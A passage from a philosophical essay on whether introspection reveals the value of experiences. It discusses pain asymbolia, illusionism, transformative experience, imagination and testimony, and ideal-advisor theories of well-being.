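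Rawlette tried to support the idea of a common quality with evidence from neuroscience. She told 80,000 Hours that physical pain and intense sadness both involve a region of the brain stem called the periaqueductal gray, and that opioids reduce both pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. This is some evidence that unpleasant experiences have something in common, though pain and sadness could share a brain mechanism without feeling alike in any respect. Her use of such evidence suggests that introspection is less decisive than she and Sinhababu need it to be.

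Haybron's doubts matter more for giving advice than for the claim that pleasure is good. A man who has failed to notice his headache can still know that headaches are bad. But he may give the wrong answer when an advisor asks how he has been feeling, and he may make the wrong choice if he relies on his memories to decide whether to buy a new refrigerator.

### Pain that people do not mind

Pain asymbolia raises the question of whether the badness of pain lies in the sensation at all. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients smiled when they pricked her palm, said it hurt, then laughed and held out her hand for more. Berthier and colleagues' patients also failed to react normally to threatening gestures. Such patients seem to recognise pain but not to mind it.

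More common treatments can have a similar effect. Rawlette notes that people who take morphine or oxycodone often say that the pain is still there but that they no longer care about it. Doctors have reported the same after lobotomies and damage to the anterior cingulate cortex. Some philosophers conclude that pain is bad only because of how people react to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps, and claims that pain would not hurt "if you could just relax and enjoy it".

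Sharon Street poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that pain is bad whatever people's attitudes are. If a sensation can be a pain without the person reacting against it, then somebody might enjoy a pain, and it would be odd to insist that it was still bad. If it can't, then the badness of pain depends on the reaction.

Rawlette replies that the reaction is itself partly a feeling. In her view, an ordinary pain combines a bodily sensation, such as burning or throbbing, with a further feeling of badness. Morphine removes the feeling of badness and leaves the sensation. The badness of that feeling doesn't depend on any further reaction to it, so Street has not shown that badness depends on attitudes. Kahane made the same move when he suggested that disliking a pain may change how it feels.

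Street could ask whether a person might have Rawlette's feeling of badness and not mind it either. If so, the dilemma starts again. If not, the feeling of badness may just be the state of minding something, which Street could then say is an attitude after all.

Philosophers who have studied asymbolia disagree about what the patients lack:

- Nikola Grahek thinks their *pains* are abnormal. The patients have the sensation of pain without the part that makes it unpleasant and makes people want to stop it.
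- Colin Klein thinks the *patients* are abnormal. They feel pain much as others do, but they have lost the capacity to care about their own bodies, which would also explain why threats do not trouble them.
- David Bain combines these accounts. He thinks that because the patients no longer care about their bodies, their pains lack the element that presents something as bad, and so do not hurt.

Rawlette can accept Grahek's or Bain's account, since on both of them the unpleasant part of pain is missing. Klein's is harder for her to accept. If the patients' pains feel just like anyone else's, she has to say that these pains are bad for people who laugh at them, or else give up the idea that how a pain feels is enough to make it bad. The patients' indifference to threats is some evidence for a general loss of concern, so it favours Klein and Bain over Grahek. It does not decide between Klein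 and Bain, who disagree about whether the patients' pains are still unpleasant. The only direct evidence on that question is the reports of patients who smile as they say "it hurts".

Even on Grahek's account, the patients give us reason to be cautious about introspection. People who introspect an ordinary pain usually think they are aware of one bad thing. If Grahek is right, they are aware of two things, only one of which is bad, and the difference became clear only through cases involving brain damage and morphine.

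### If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion

*Illusionists* think that introspection is wrong about something much more basic. In their view, people are disposed to believe that their experiences have felt qualities, but nothing has such qualities. They think the brain processes information about a tomato or a burn, then misrepresents that processing as felt redness or pain. Illusionists accept that people see tomatoes, and that they cry out and beg for painkillers, but deny that there is anything it is like, in the philosophers' sense, to do so.

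François Kammerer asked in 2019 what illusionists should say about value, given that torture seems bad largely because of how it feels. If they say only felt qualities make experiences good or bad, they must conclude that torture is not bad in the way everyone supposed. If they say something else makes torture bad, such as the victim's desperate wish for it to stop, they need a reason to think so that does not depend on how torture seems to feel. He later argued that even people who accept phenomenal consciousness but think it is entirely physical should doubt that it has special moral importance.

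Sinhababu and Rawlette would both lose their evidence if illusionism were true. Introspection could not reliably report a felt goodness that does not exist, and people could not have got the concept of goodness from it. Sinhababu thinks that doubting introspection this much leads to a bizarre kind of scepticism. Many people will agree with him, because few things seem more certain to a person with toothache than that it hurts. An illusionist will answer that the illusion would produce exactly this certainty. This answer is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to believe in the illusion, so the case for illusionism needs other support, such as the difficulty of fitting felt qualities into a physical world.

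People would still have reason to relieve pain if illusionism were true. Nora learned that pain is bad by watching people try to escape it, and illusionists can learn this the same way. But they would have to treat what they see as evidence about what people want, not about a hidden feeling behind the wanting. An illusionist hedonist would then be hard to tell from someone who thinks that what is good for people is getting what they want.

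In *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, Broi (2026) reaches a similar point without denying that pleasure has a feel. Suppose that the feel of pleasure is just a physical or functional state. Psychologists generally think that this state motivates people, among other things, to continue the pleasure itself. Pleasure would then always be the object of something like a desire. If nothing else about pleasure makes it good, its value would depend on this desire and so would not be objective. Broi suggests that people who want to avoid this result should probably deny that the feel of pleasure reduces to anything physical or functional.

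This is awkward for Sinhababu, who holds that pleasure is an objective part of the natural world and that its goodness does not depend on anyone's attitudes. He could reject the assumption that only the desire makes pleasure good, since a state might always involve a desire and still be good because of how it feels. But if the feel and the desire are the same state, it is hard to say how these two explanations differ. Broi's argument is also less damaging than illusionism, because it threatens the objectivity of pleasure's value but not the claim that pleasure is good for the person who has it.

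### One source of knowledge or the only one

Someone can accept that introspection gives people knowledge about value without accepting hedonism, as Lee deliberately does. He argues that the way an experience feels can put people in a position to know that it is good or bad, but he leaves open whether friendship and knowledge are good too, and whether people learn about those in some other way. To defend this modest conclusion he needs only one clear case, such as a severe burn, and no claim about the *Odyssey*.

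To reach hedonism, Sinhababu has to show that every other source of moral belief fails, but his argument from disagreement may also undermine his own premises. He relies on answers to whether morality is objective, whether pleasure is a felt quality, and what makes a process reliable, and philosophers disagree widely about all three. If widespread disagreement discredits moral intuition, it seems to discredit whatever philosophers use to answer these questions too. Sinhababu says that people disagree less about how to form beliefs than about morality. That may be true of people in general, but it is hardly true of those who have thought about his premises.

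His two statements of the conclusion also differ. In the earlier paper he says that we should *doubt* whether anything other than pleasure is good, while in the later essay he says that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing, because there is not enough evidence for any other. He then suggests that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, because this is simpler than supposing that they are two things that happen to coincide. He compares this to how scientists conclude that water is H2O without testing all the water in the world, because H2O is the only form of water they have found. Likewise, he thinks, pleasure is the only form of goodness that reliable processes have revealed.

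The comparison fails. The scientists' tests could have shown that some water was made of something else. But introspection, as Sinhababu himself says, reveals nothing beyond experience, so it could never have shown that knowledge or friendship was good, even if they were. Its results therefore do not make it probable that pleasure is the only good thing, let alone that pleasure and goodness are identical.

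Rawlette is more hesitant about this than her theory requires. She told 80,000 Hours that she feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has a value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspects this is only a strong preference, because she cannot see how anyone could know about such a value, but adds that people may not understand the world well enough to rule it out. Like Wendell in his judgement about Phoebe, she cannot point to a felt quality that supports the belief, but neither of them has been given a good reason to think that only felt qualities could.

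Which of the two conclusions we draw affects how much the colour-blind scientist needs to know. If pleasure is the only good, he only has to estimate how much pleasure seeing colour would bring his client, and other patients' reports might help him do that better than having seen red himself would. If introspection is only one source of evidence among several, his client might also value seeing colour because it would show her more of the world, and could reasonably want that even if he correctly predicted that it would make her life no more pleasant.

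## Imagination, recombination and testimony as routes to unlived experiences

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume described a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When the man sees all the other blues arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices a bigger difference between two neighbouring shades than between any others. Hume expected most people to agree that the man could imagine the missing shade. This conflicted with Hume's principle that every simple idea copies an earlier experience. He admitted the exception but kept the principle, saying the case was too unusual to matter.

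The exception matters more to an advisor, who often has to judge experiences close to ones he has had. Hume's own examples suggest three things an imaginer might try to do:

- **Fill a gap.** The man with the missing blue knows the shades on either side of it. Conee's Martha is in the same position with cherry red.
- **Combine known things.** Someone who has seen gold and has seen mountains can imagine a golden mountain.
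- **Extend to a new kind.** A man born blind has nothing to start from when he tries to imagine blue. Hume thought the same was true of anyone who tries to imagine the taste of pineapple without having eaten one.

It is less clear whether someone can imagine the taste of pineapple without having tried it than whether a blind person can imagine colour. Someone who has eaten mangoes and lemons already knows something about sweetness, sourness and the smell of ripe fruit, so perhaps she could combine these to imagine pineapple. Philosophers also disagree about whether parenthood and war are new combinations of familiar feelings or are as new to a beginner as colour is to the blind.

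### Paul's argument and Cath's reply

L. A. Paul takes the second view in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if nobody can know what it is like without having it. Her examples include tasting durian fruit, gaining a new sense, going to war and having a child. People often make big decisions by imagining each option and choosing the one they expect to be better. Paul thinks this is irrational when one option is transformative, because they cannot imagine what it would be like and so cannot assign it a value.

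Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reconstructs the main part of her argument as follows:

1. You can know what an experience is like only if you have had it.
2. You can judge the subjective value of an experience, even roughly, only if you know what it is like.
3. So you can judge the subjective value of an experience, even roughly, only if you have had it.

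"Subjective value" here means the value of what it is like to have the experience.

Cath suspects that "know what it is like" changes meaning between 1 and 2, because this knowledge comes in grades. A veteran has *gold* knowledge of going to war, since her idea of how it feels comes from having been there. Suppose an ambulance officer reads *What It Is Like to Go to War*, by the Vietnam veteran Karl Marlantes. When she reads about men in shock, she can remember a night at work and think that war must feel partly like *this*. Cath calls her knowledge *silver*. Someone who reads the same book with no similar experiences gains only *bronze* knowledge.

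Premise 1 is true of gold knowledge by definition but false of silver and bronze knowledge. The argument therefore works only if premise 2 is also about gold knowledge, and it is far from obvious that people need gold knowledge to make a rough judgement of value.

Cath supports this with a point about memory. Paul allows that a woman who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye can decide whether to go again by imagining another holiday there. But the imagined holiday will be a poor copy of a real one. Similarly, when the parent of an eight-year-old tries to recall the first weeks with her newborn, she will recover only some of what she felt. Cath argues that if poor copies are good enough when people make them from past experiences of the same kind, they could also be good enough when people make them from similar experiences of a different kind.

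This shows that we shouldn't reject a copy just because it is imperfect. But two equally imperfect copies can leave out different things. Paul could say that parental love gives parenthood most of its value, and that people without children always leave it out when they imagine being parents. Cath answers that parental love has a lot in common with the love people feel for a younger sibling or an ageing parent. He is probably right that these kinds of love have something in common, but that doesn't settle whether they share the part that matters most.

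Cath accepts Paul's conclusion for new senses. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has one chance at an operation that would let him see. Nothing he has heard or touched is enough like seeing for him to judge, even roughly, how good it would be to see a sunset. For other cases, Cath suggests that whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. War might be transformative for a sheltered teenager and much less so for the ambulance officer.

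Cath also mentions a 2022 article in which Mathony and Messerli used a meta-analysis of research on how well people predict their feelings. They concluded that people predict how happy an experience will make them equally inaccurately whether or not it is transformative. This result offers little support for imagination, since people predict badly in both cases. Cath does not rely on it, because Paul could deny that predicting happiness is the same as grasping what an experience is like.

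### Imagination as a skill

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, argues that good imaginers can reach many of the experiences that Paul thinks are out of reach. They can use *imaginative scaffolding*, starting from experiences they have had, then adding, removing and changing things in stages. For example, a hiker who knows other desert trails and has seen pictures of an oasis can work out what it is like to hike to one.

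Kind also doubts that anyone can say which experiences are of a new kind. Eating another strawberry is not, and eating a first durian supposedly is, but it is harder to classify a first pear for someone who has eaten plenty of apples. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand, but someone who has climbed Kilimanjaro and used crampons and an oxygen mask has already had dangerous, exhausting, high-altitude experiences. The only new kind of experience left for her seems to be "climbing Everest", which is as narrow as "eating this strawberry".

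According to Kind, most people who say they could not have imagined parental love saw friends with a newborn, tried to imagine it for a few minutes or seconds, and gave up. Nobody would judge any other skill after so little practice. Kind's son practised a trick table-tennis serve hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before he could do it about one time in three. She recommends imagining smaller parts of parenthood first and building up from those.

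She also describes some people with remarkable imaginations. Nikola Tesla designed and ran machines in his head before he drew them. Temple Grandin imagined cattle of different sizes and breeds moving through her handling equipment, and corrected her mistakes before anyone built it. The origami artist Satoshi Kamiya designed a paper dragon with a thousand scales by picturing it finished and then unfolding it in his mind.

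These people show that imagination can be very accurate about how things fit together and move, which is different from being accurate about an unfamiliar feeling. They could also check their results, Grandin by finding out whether her equipment worked and Kind's son by seeing where the ball went. Someone who practises imagining parental love can check her accuracy only once she has a child, which is too late to help her decide whether to have one. She could still practise on smaller things, such as imagining what it will be like to own a dog or look after a niece for a week, and then compare this with what happens.

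Kind has met a few people at her talks who said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before they became parents, and all of them said they had got it more or less right. This is encouraging, but people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. Kind also leaves open whether successfully imagining a kind of love one has never felt produces that same feeling or something else.

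Kind is least confident that scaffolding would work for Mary in her black-and-white room or for people who might one day acquire an electric or magnetic sense. Scaffolding builds on experiences a person has already had, and red seems to have no parts that Mary has already experienced. Paul Churchland suggested that red might have parts that nobody has noticed. Trained musicians can imagine the sound of an unfamiliar chord when someone names its notes, though an untrained listener may hear a chord as a single sound. Perhaps Mary could imagine red in the same way, by combining its parts.

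But the musicians have heard the notes before. For Mary to do the same, red would need to have parts, and she would need to have seen all of them in black, white and grey things. She might get its lightness that way, but it is hard to see where she would get its redness. Kind claims only that we should not rule out that Mary could imagine red. She adds that even if Mary cannot, few everyday decisions are like Mary's case, but the woman with achromatopsia faces one that is.

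### A colour outside the normal range

Researchers have shown people a colour that nobody sees in ordinary life. The human retina has three types of cone, called L, M and S because they respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt to stimulate M cones alone. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's eye, tracked its movements, and aimed about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at individual cones. They named the resulting colour "olo".

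The participants saw olo in a small square slightly to one side of where they were looking. Five people took part in the study and made 222 colour matches in total. To match olo to the purest natural blue-greens (501 to 512 nanometres), they all had to dilute it with white light, so olo was more saturated than any colour in normal vision. They consistently rated its saturation as 4 out of 4, and gave natural colours of matching hue an average of 2.9. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the participants saw only the ordinary colour of the laser. The researchers estimate that even when they aimed correctly, only a third of the light that cones captured went to the intended cone, so olo in its ideal form might look more extreme.

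Olo is new, but not in the way that colour would be new to a blind man. The participants called it "teal", "green" and "blue-greenish". It seems to lie just past the end of a series of shades they already knew, whereas Hume's missing blue lies in the middle of one. The researchers did not test whether anyone could imagine olo beforehand by picturing a more and more vivid teal.

This might not have worked. The hue a person sees can shift as a colour becomes more saturated, and Fong and colleagues note that olo's hue may therefore differ slightly from that of its best match. Someone who kept the hue constant and increased the saturation might get the wrong colour. Unlike Hume's man, who can check his missing blue against the shades on both sides of it, someone imagining olo has known colours on only one side.

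### Knowing roughly what an experience is like

People who have only read about the color olo know that it looks more like teal than like red. According to Lee's *Knowing What It's Like*, such comparisons give people approximate knowledge of what an experience is like. He thinks that even David Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, may have known that it tastes more like soy sauce than like milk.

Lee argues that knowing what it is like is always a matter of degree, even for people who have had the experience. He imagines Ms. Scarlet, who has lived in a black-and-white room. Her captors begin letting her spend five minutes a day in another room with 100 labelled colour chips, each a different shade of red. After each visit, they test her on the chips without their labels. She sees scarlet on the first day but confuses it with vermilion and crimson. A hundred days later, she rarely makes a mistake.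 If a single look had taught her exactly what it is like to see scarlet, it would be hard to explain what she learned on the other days.

Lee measures how exact this knowledge is by the proportion of possibilities it rules out. Suppose we list every candidate for what an experience might be like. Someone's knowledge of the experience is scored from 0, if she can rule out none of the candidates, to 1, if she can rule out all but one. She is in a position to know a particular fact about the experience if that fact holds for all the remaining candidates. For example, Lee's Professor Gray, who cannot see colours, can know that seeing scarlet is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet, but he cannot tell scarlet from most other colours.

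We would not normally say that Professor Gray *knows what it is like* to see scarlet. Lee explains that in everyday speech, the standard for knowing varies with the context. If you know only that a seminar is some time this afternoon, you know approximately when it starts, but people would not say you know when it starts.

Lee's idea can be extended to value. Someone can know that an experience would be bad for her if it would be bad on every candidate she has not ruled out, so she may need only a rough idea of what it is like. Suppose patients tell Ruth that a medical procedure feels like a burn, a scald or an electric shock. This leaves many candidates, but they are all bad. Now suppose she has narrowed the taste of durian to two candidates, one that she would love and one that would disgust her. She knows what durian tastes like much more exactly than she knows what the procedure feels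 like, but she doesn't know whether she would like it.

Paul and Cath therefore disagree about whether people without children can ever rule out enough candidates for what parenthood is like to judge its value even roughly. Paul has to say that the remaining candidates always differ too much in value. Cath can say that reading, talking to parents and loving other people sometimes rule out enough of them. But to make the judgement, a person also needs to be able to tell how good each remaining candidate would be. Ruth can do this for burns and scalds because she has been hurt before.

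### What testimony can pass on

Comparisons between experiences are easy to put into words. In *Objective Phenomenology*, Lee argues that people can understand facts about an experience's structure without having had that kind of experience. That olo is more saturated than teal is presumably such a fact. People giving testimony can also tell others which of their memories to draw on, as Marlantes does for the ambulance officer, or warn them that an experience is less like their own than they supposed.

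Testimony can also mislead people who rely on it. Cath gives the example of Eric, an American whose Australian friends tell him for fun that Vegemite is sweet and tastes of liquorice. Eric imagines the taste accordingly and gets it completely wrong. Even honest testimony may be true only of the speaker. If Marama enjoys caving and Bill is claustrophobic, her description may leave out everything that would matter to him. Bill can allow for this if he knows how he feels in other small spaces.

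Simulations have similar problems. In 2017, an Australian charity had chief executives wear virtual reality headsets that simulated being homeless. Critics said, among other things, that the executives knew it was not real and would soon be over. Cath replies to such objections that a simulation can give partial knowledge if it shares some felt qualities with the real experience. That is true, but an executive who knows when he is going home may miss the worst part of being homeless, which is not knowing when it will end.

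In *Communicating your point of view*, Faulkner (2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that people can pass on what an experience is like. When a physicist tells a layman that E = mc², he can come to know it without understanding the evidence. Faulkner thinks this is possible because physicists could in principle give him grounds that would let him know it for himself. Someone who has seen red cannot give others such grounds for knowing what it is like, because hers are available only from her own point of view. When she describes them to other people, she leaves out what gave her the knowledge.

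Faulkner thinks the same thing explains a common unease about moral testimony. In Alison Hills's example, an extremist called Ron wants to kill Tamara and refrains only because his rabbi has told him it would be wrong. Ron does the right thing but does not act well. Hills says he doesn't understand why killing her is wrong. Faulkner adds that even if Ron learned to give the right reasons, they might still not move him. He thinks that to have moral knowledge, a person must see a situation as a good person would and be moved by it, and nobody can pass this on in words. Similarly, a person may need to see a painting for herself to know that it is beautiful.

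The comparison is useful but incomplete. People who distrust moral testimony mainly object to someone relying on it when he could think the matter through himself. The colour-blind scientist cannot work out how red looks by thinking harder, so it would be strange to blame him for asking. Faulkner also allows that a hearer can treat what someone says as evidence, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. The scientist can learn this way that patients enjoy seeing colour. But if the value of seeing colour is more like the beauty of a painting, a patient who tells him that red is beautiful cannot pass on how red looks or her appreciation of it.

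Faulkner is nevertheless fairly optimistic about conversation, because listeners can not only believe what they hear but also use it to imagine the speaker's point of view. He thinks listeners with the right experiences to draw on can come to know what the speaker knows, and that this knowledge is no worse than the speaker's. Cath would call it silver, and he and Faulkner agree that Mary cannot get it.

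A speaker's experience can also be hard to imagine when the speaker has different values. Richard Moran pointed out that readers can easily imagine a version of *Macbeth* in which Macbeth does not kill Duncan, but resist imagining one in which the murder was unfortunate only because it kept Macbeth awake. An advisor might have had all the same experiences as his client and still find it hard to imagine how they seem to someone whose values he rejects.

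### Valuing foods that nobody has tasted

*Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories* (Barron, Dolan and Behrens, 2013) studied how people value new combinations of familiar things. The researchers scanned participants' brains while they chose between new foods, each made from two foods they knew but had not tasted together. A 2018 review, *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, gives tea-jelly and pea-mousse as examples.

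The researchers relied on the tendency of brain areas to respond less when they process the same thing twice in quick succession. For instance, a weaker response to tea just after someone has thought about tea-jelly suggests that the area was already representing tea. From such effects, they concluded that participants imagined a new food by reactivating separate memories of its ingredients together in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex. They also found new associations between these memories, but only for a short time.

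After the scan, participants bid for the foods in an auction. In this type of auction, the experimenter draws a price at random after each bid, and the bidder buys the food at that price if her bid was at least as high. She therefore has no reason to bid more or less than she thinks the food is worth.

The study supports the view that people can combine memories to value something they have never experienced. But the bids show only what people expected tea-jelly to be worth to them. To find out whether they were right, researchers would have to let them eat some and then bid again.

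### A combination that works and one that does not

Cath has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road in Melbourne, but he thinks he has a good idea of what it would be like. He has eaten kiwifruit elsewhere and has often walked down that road. He has presumably also eaten other things while walking, so he knows that neither activity changes the other very much. He can even imagine doing it while elated, because he has been elated before and knows that the street would look more enchanting than usual and that he would still find his way home.

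Suppose that Clara brushes her teeth every morning and drinks orange juice every afternoon, but has never drunk it straight after brushing. She imagines a sweet, sharp taste with some mint in it. When she tries it, the juice is horribly bitter. The usual explanation is that a detergent in the toothpaste dulls sweet tastes and brings out bitter ones. Clara knew toothpaste and orange juice as well as Cath knew kiwifruit and Sydney Road, but she wrongly assumed that each would taste much the same when combined with the other.

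Clara could not have noticed her mistake just by imagining harder. She started from familiar things, as Cath did, and what she imagined may have been just as vivid. This is a problem for any account that relies on vivid imagining to judge value, such as Lewis's theory of value. Clara seemed to have all the ingredients she needed, but an imaginer can sometimes tell that one is missing. Cath, for example, doubts that he could imagine the same walk on psychedelic drugs, because he has never taken any and knows that they can change everything else.

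Clara could have asked herself whether she had ever tasted anything else just after brushing her teeth. If she had, she would have known something about how toothpaste combines with other tastes, not just what it tastes like alone. She could also have tested her imagination on other new combinations and kept a record of how often she was right. The record would help only with similar cases, because being good at imagining new sandwiches would not show that she was good at imagining parenthood.

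Her best option was probably to ask people who had known both tastes separately before they combined them. They might not have been able to describe the result, but they could have told her whether it surprised them. Similarly, a couple thinking about having a child can ask parents who were once in a similar position what they had expected, how the reality differed, and whether the difference changed their minds about how good it was. If most of these parents were badly wrong, the couple should not trust their own imagination much.

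Parents' memories of what they expected are unreliable, so it would be better if they had written their expectations down. The colour-blind scientist could ask patients who are about to have gene therapy to do this. By comparing what they wrote with what they said a year after surgery, he could find out whether people who have never seen colour tend to overestimate how much they will enjoy it, even though he still could not imagine colour himself.

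## What theories of the ideal advisor require it to know

Full-information theories make a person's good depend on what she would want if she were fully informed, so they have to say what full information includes. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill required experience of the pleasures being compared. He thought one pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly all the people "who have experience of both" prefer it, and not from a sense of duty. His competent judges also had to be equally capable of enjoying both, so having experienced them was not enough.

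By this standard, the colour-blind scientist cannot judge whether his client would be better off seeing colour. Most people who see colour can't either, because they have never lived without it. The painter who lost his colour vision as an adult seems to qualify, but he gave two different verdicts a few years apart.

### From competent judges to full information

Mill's test relied on other people, whose preferences might differ from the client's. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the test helped inspire many later theories, most of which rely instead on a better-informed version of the client.

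Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements on this better-informed self grow. A man may want a drug because he does not know what it will do to him in ten years, so we ask what he would want if he had the information. He may not understand the information, so we also suppose he is clever enough to. To choose between two films, he would need to know how each would affect him, and Shemmer thinks that only someone who has seen a film knows this. So we suppose he has experienced every life open to him. But if he is a labourer who never went to school, and his informed self has learned to love proving theorems, that self's wish to work on a hard mathematical problem is little evidence of what would be good for him.

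Peter Railton tried to avoid this result in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, whatever he would drink himself. Most people now mean this theory when they speak of an ideal advisor.

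Railton's theory and its main relatives set these conditions:

| Philosopher | Whose response counts | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Competent judges | Both pleasures, from experience |
| Henry Sidgwick | The person, when forming desires | "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting what is desired |
| Roderick Firth (1952) | An ideal observer, who settles what is right or wrong | Every non-ethical fact; the observer must also be "omnipercipient", able to imagine the facts as vividly as if perceiving them |
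| Richard Brandt (1979) | The person, after repeated reflection | The relevant available information, pictured "in an ideally vivid way" |
| Railton | The informed self, advising the actual self | Everything about the person and his circumstances, being "fully and vividly informed" |

Only Mill says outright that the judge must have had the experience. The others ask for vividness, which can mean two things. A smoker may know the risk of lung disease but never picture himself fighting for breath. Brandt's repeated reflection would help him, because he can already imagine this and only has to bring it to mind. The colour-blind scientist could not picture red however often he went over the trial results. He can be an ideal advisor if vividness only means bringing to mind what one can already imagine, but not if it also means knowing how unfamiliar experiences feel. Lonnie's case does not help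 us choose between these meanings, since his advisor mainly needs to know about dehydration.

Firth required his ideal observer to be omnipercipient as well as omniscient. He may only have been guarding against the smoker's failing, so this requirement doesn't show that he thought someone could know all the facts and still not know what things are like. He accepted that a description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such a being is too remote for us to know how it would react, or why its reactions should bind us. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, which people construct in imagination after noticing how others judge them and correcting for ignorance and self-interest. Smith's spectator can imagine being another person in that person's situation, but it has only a human imagination. It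 could fairly judge a quarrel between neighbours, but it is much less clear that it could judge what seeing colour would add to a life without it.

### Lewis's ideal valuer

David Lewis made imagination central to his theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires his next dose but wishes he did not does not value it. Conditions are ideal when people have the fullest *imaginative acquaintance* humanly possible, which means they imagine vividly and thoroughly how it would be for the thing to be so. This differs from acquaintance in Russell's sense because what people imagine need not exist.

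Sobel points out that Lewis required the advisor to have completely accurate powers of imagination, but not to know every truth. Clara's case shows that the accuracy is essential, because she vividly imagines drinking orange juice after using toothpaste but gets the taste wrong.

This theory fits well with the ability hypothesis. Before she tastes Vegemite, Ruth already has all the information about it, in Lewis's view, but she cannot imagine the taste, so she is not in ideal conditions for valuing it. Lewis took valuing to be a kind of desire, and someone can have all the information about a thing and still be badly placed to form a desire about it. In his theory of value, the kind of imaginative experiment people use to find out whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream also settles what is valuable, when they do it as well as human beings can.

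On Lewis's theory, Ruth can at least *know* whether the taste of Vegemite is a value. He reduced facts about value to facts about our psychology, which he thought Ruth could work out from the physical facts. She could therefore calculate what people would desire to desire if they imagined the taste accurately, even though she would not be fit to give that verdict herself. The same would be true of a colour-blind scientist with complete information, but a real one has trial results from a few dozen patients and would have to guess.

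Lewis's phrase "humanly possible" makes his theory hard to apply to the woman with achromatopsia. The fullest imaginative acquaintance she can have at present may include no colours at all, so we learn little about colour from what she would value under those conditions. If we suppose instead that she can picture colours, we are imagining a woman whose brain has changed, perhaps as much as the treatment would change it, and whose desires may have changed too. Consulting people who already see colour helps only if she would react as they do, which is what she wants to find out. Lewis denied that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but admitted that his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying this.

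### Hearing about lives and living them

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considered two ways an advisor could come to know what every possible life is like and concluded that the full-information approach is "unworkable".

The advisor might learn about the lives only from reports, however long and accurate. Sobel thought reports were not enough, because some experiences reveal things that people can't learn in any other way. Someone who accepts the ability hypothesis will deny that the reports leave out any information, but can still agree that the advisor may be unable to imagine the lives they describe.

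The advisor might instead live the lives one after another, but then earlier lives would affect later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who has already kissed people in forty lives can't find out in the forty-first what it is like to kiss someone for the first time. More generally, what a life is like depends partly on what the person has never done, and an advisor who has lived many lives will have done most of those things.

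Suppose the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. It can then experience a first kiss as a first kiss in every life. But if one life was a monk's and another a gambler's, the advisor may have found gambling empty as a monk and thought monks were wasting their lives as a gambler. When the memories come back, it has both verdicts and no obvious way to choose between them, and living more lives only adds more verdicts. The advisor also has to recall the monk's innocence while knowing everything the monk did not, so its memory of that life may no longer show what living it was like.

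The ability hypothesis might avoid some of these difficulties. If knowing what a first kiss is like is an ability, a surgeon might give it to an advisor who has never kissed anyone. The advisor would then not have to live through any lives, so their order would not matter. But it would still have to imagine the monk's life and the gambler's and prefer one, and the operation does not determine which preferences it should use to compare them.

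The painter who stopped wanting his colour vision back had a smaller version of this problem, without any surgery or amnesia. His memory of colour may have faded, or he may not have known at first what a settled life without it was like. These explanations favour different verdicts, and the idea of full information gives us no way to choose between them.

Sobel also worried that the advisor, after experiencing thousands of lives and with vastly greater powers, might see an ordinary human life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and think its actual self would be better off dead. Defenders can reply that this treats the advisor too much like a proud human being, but they still have to say what its attitude would be instead.

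Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would suspect him of malice rather than conclude that hard work is good for the actual self. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence is wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer therefore considers requiring that the advice be reasonable and that the actual self could in principle accept it, at least on the word of someone he has reason to trust. Suppose a man's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that his information allows but doesn't compel. The informed self may want the actual man to convert too, but the actual man can reasonably refuse.

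### Rosati's objection

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing between two lives, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, affects what sort of person you become. Someone who could grow more sympathetic to other people, or settle into "resolute obtuseness", has to decide which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be a kind of chameleon, with no independent personality on which to base a preference between them.

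More time, memory or intelligence would not solve this problem, because it comes from the advisor's ability to become anyone. But the objection assumes that people can fully appreciate an outlook only by having it. A novelist can often imagine a callous character well and remain kind. If the novelist grasps callousness only partially, Rosati can say that this is less than full information, but then her opponents can ask why good advice needs more than a partial grasp. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that the advisor is impossible.

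Rosati also thinks that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out other people's faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her advisor must feel for them. If the woman has no such feelings, she may not care what this more sensitive advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to have it.

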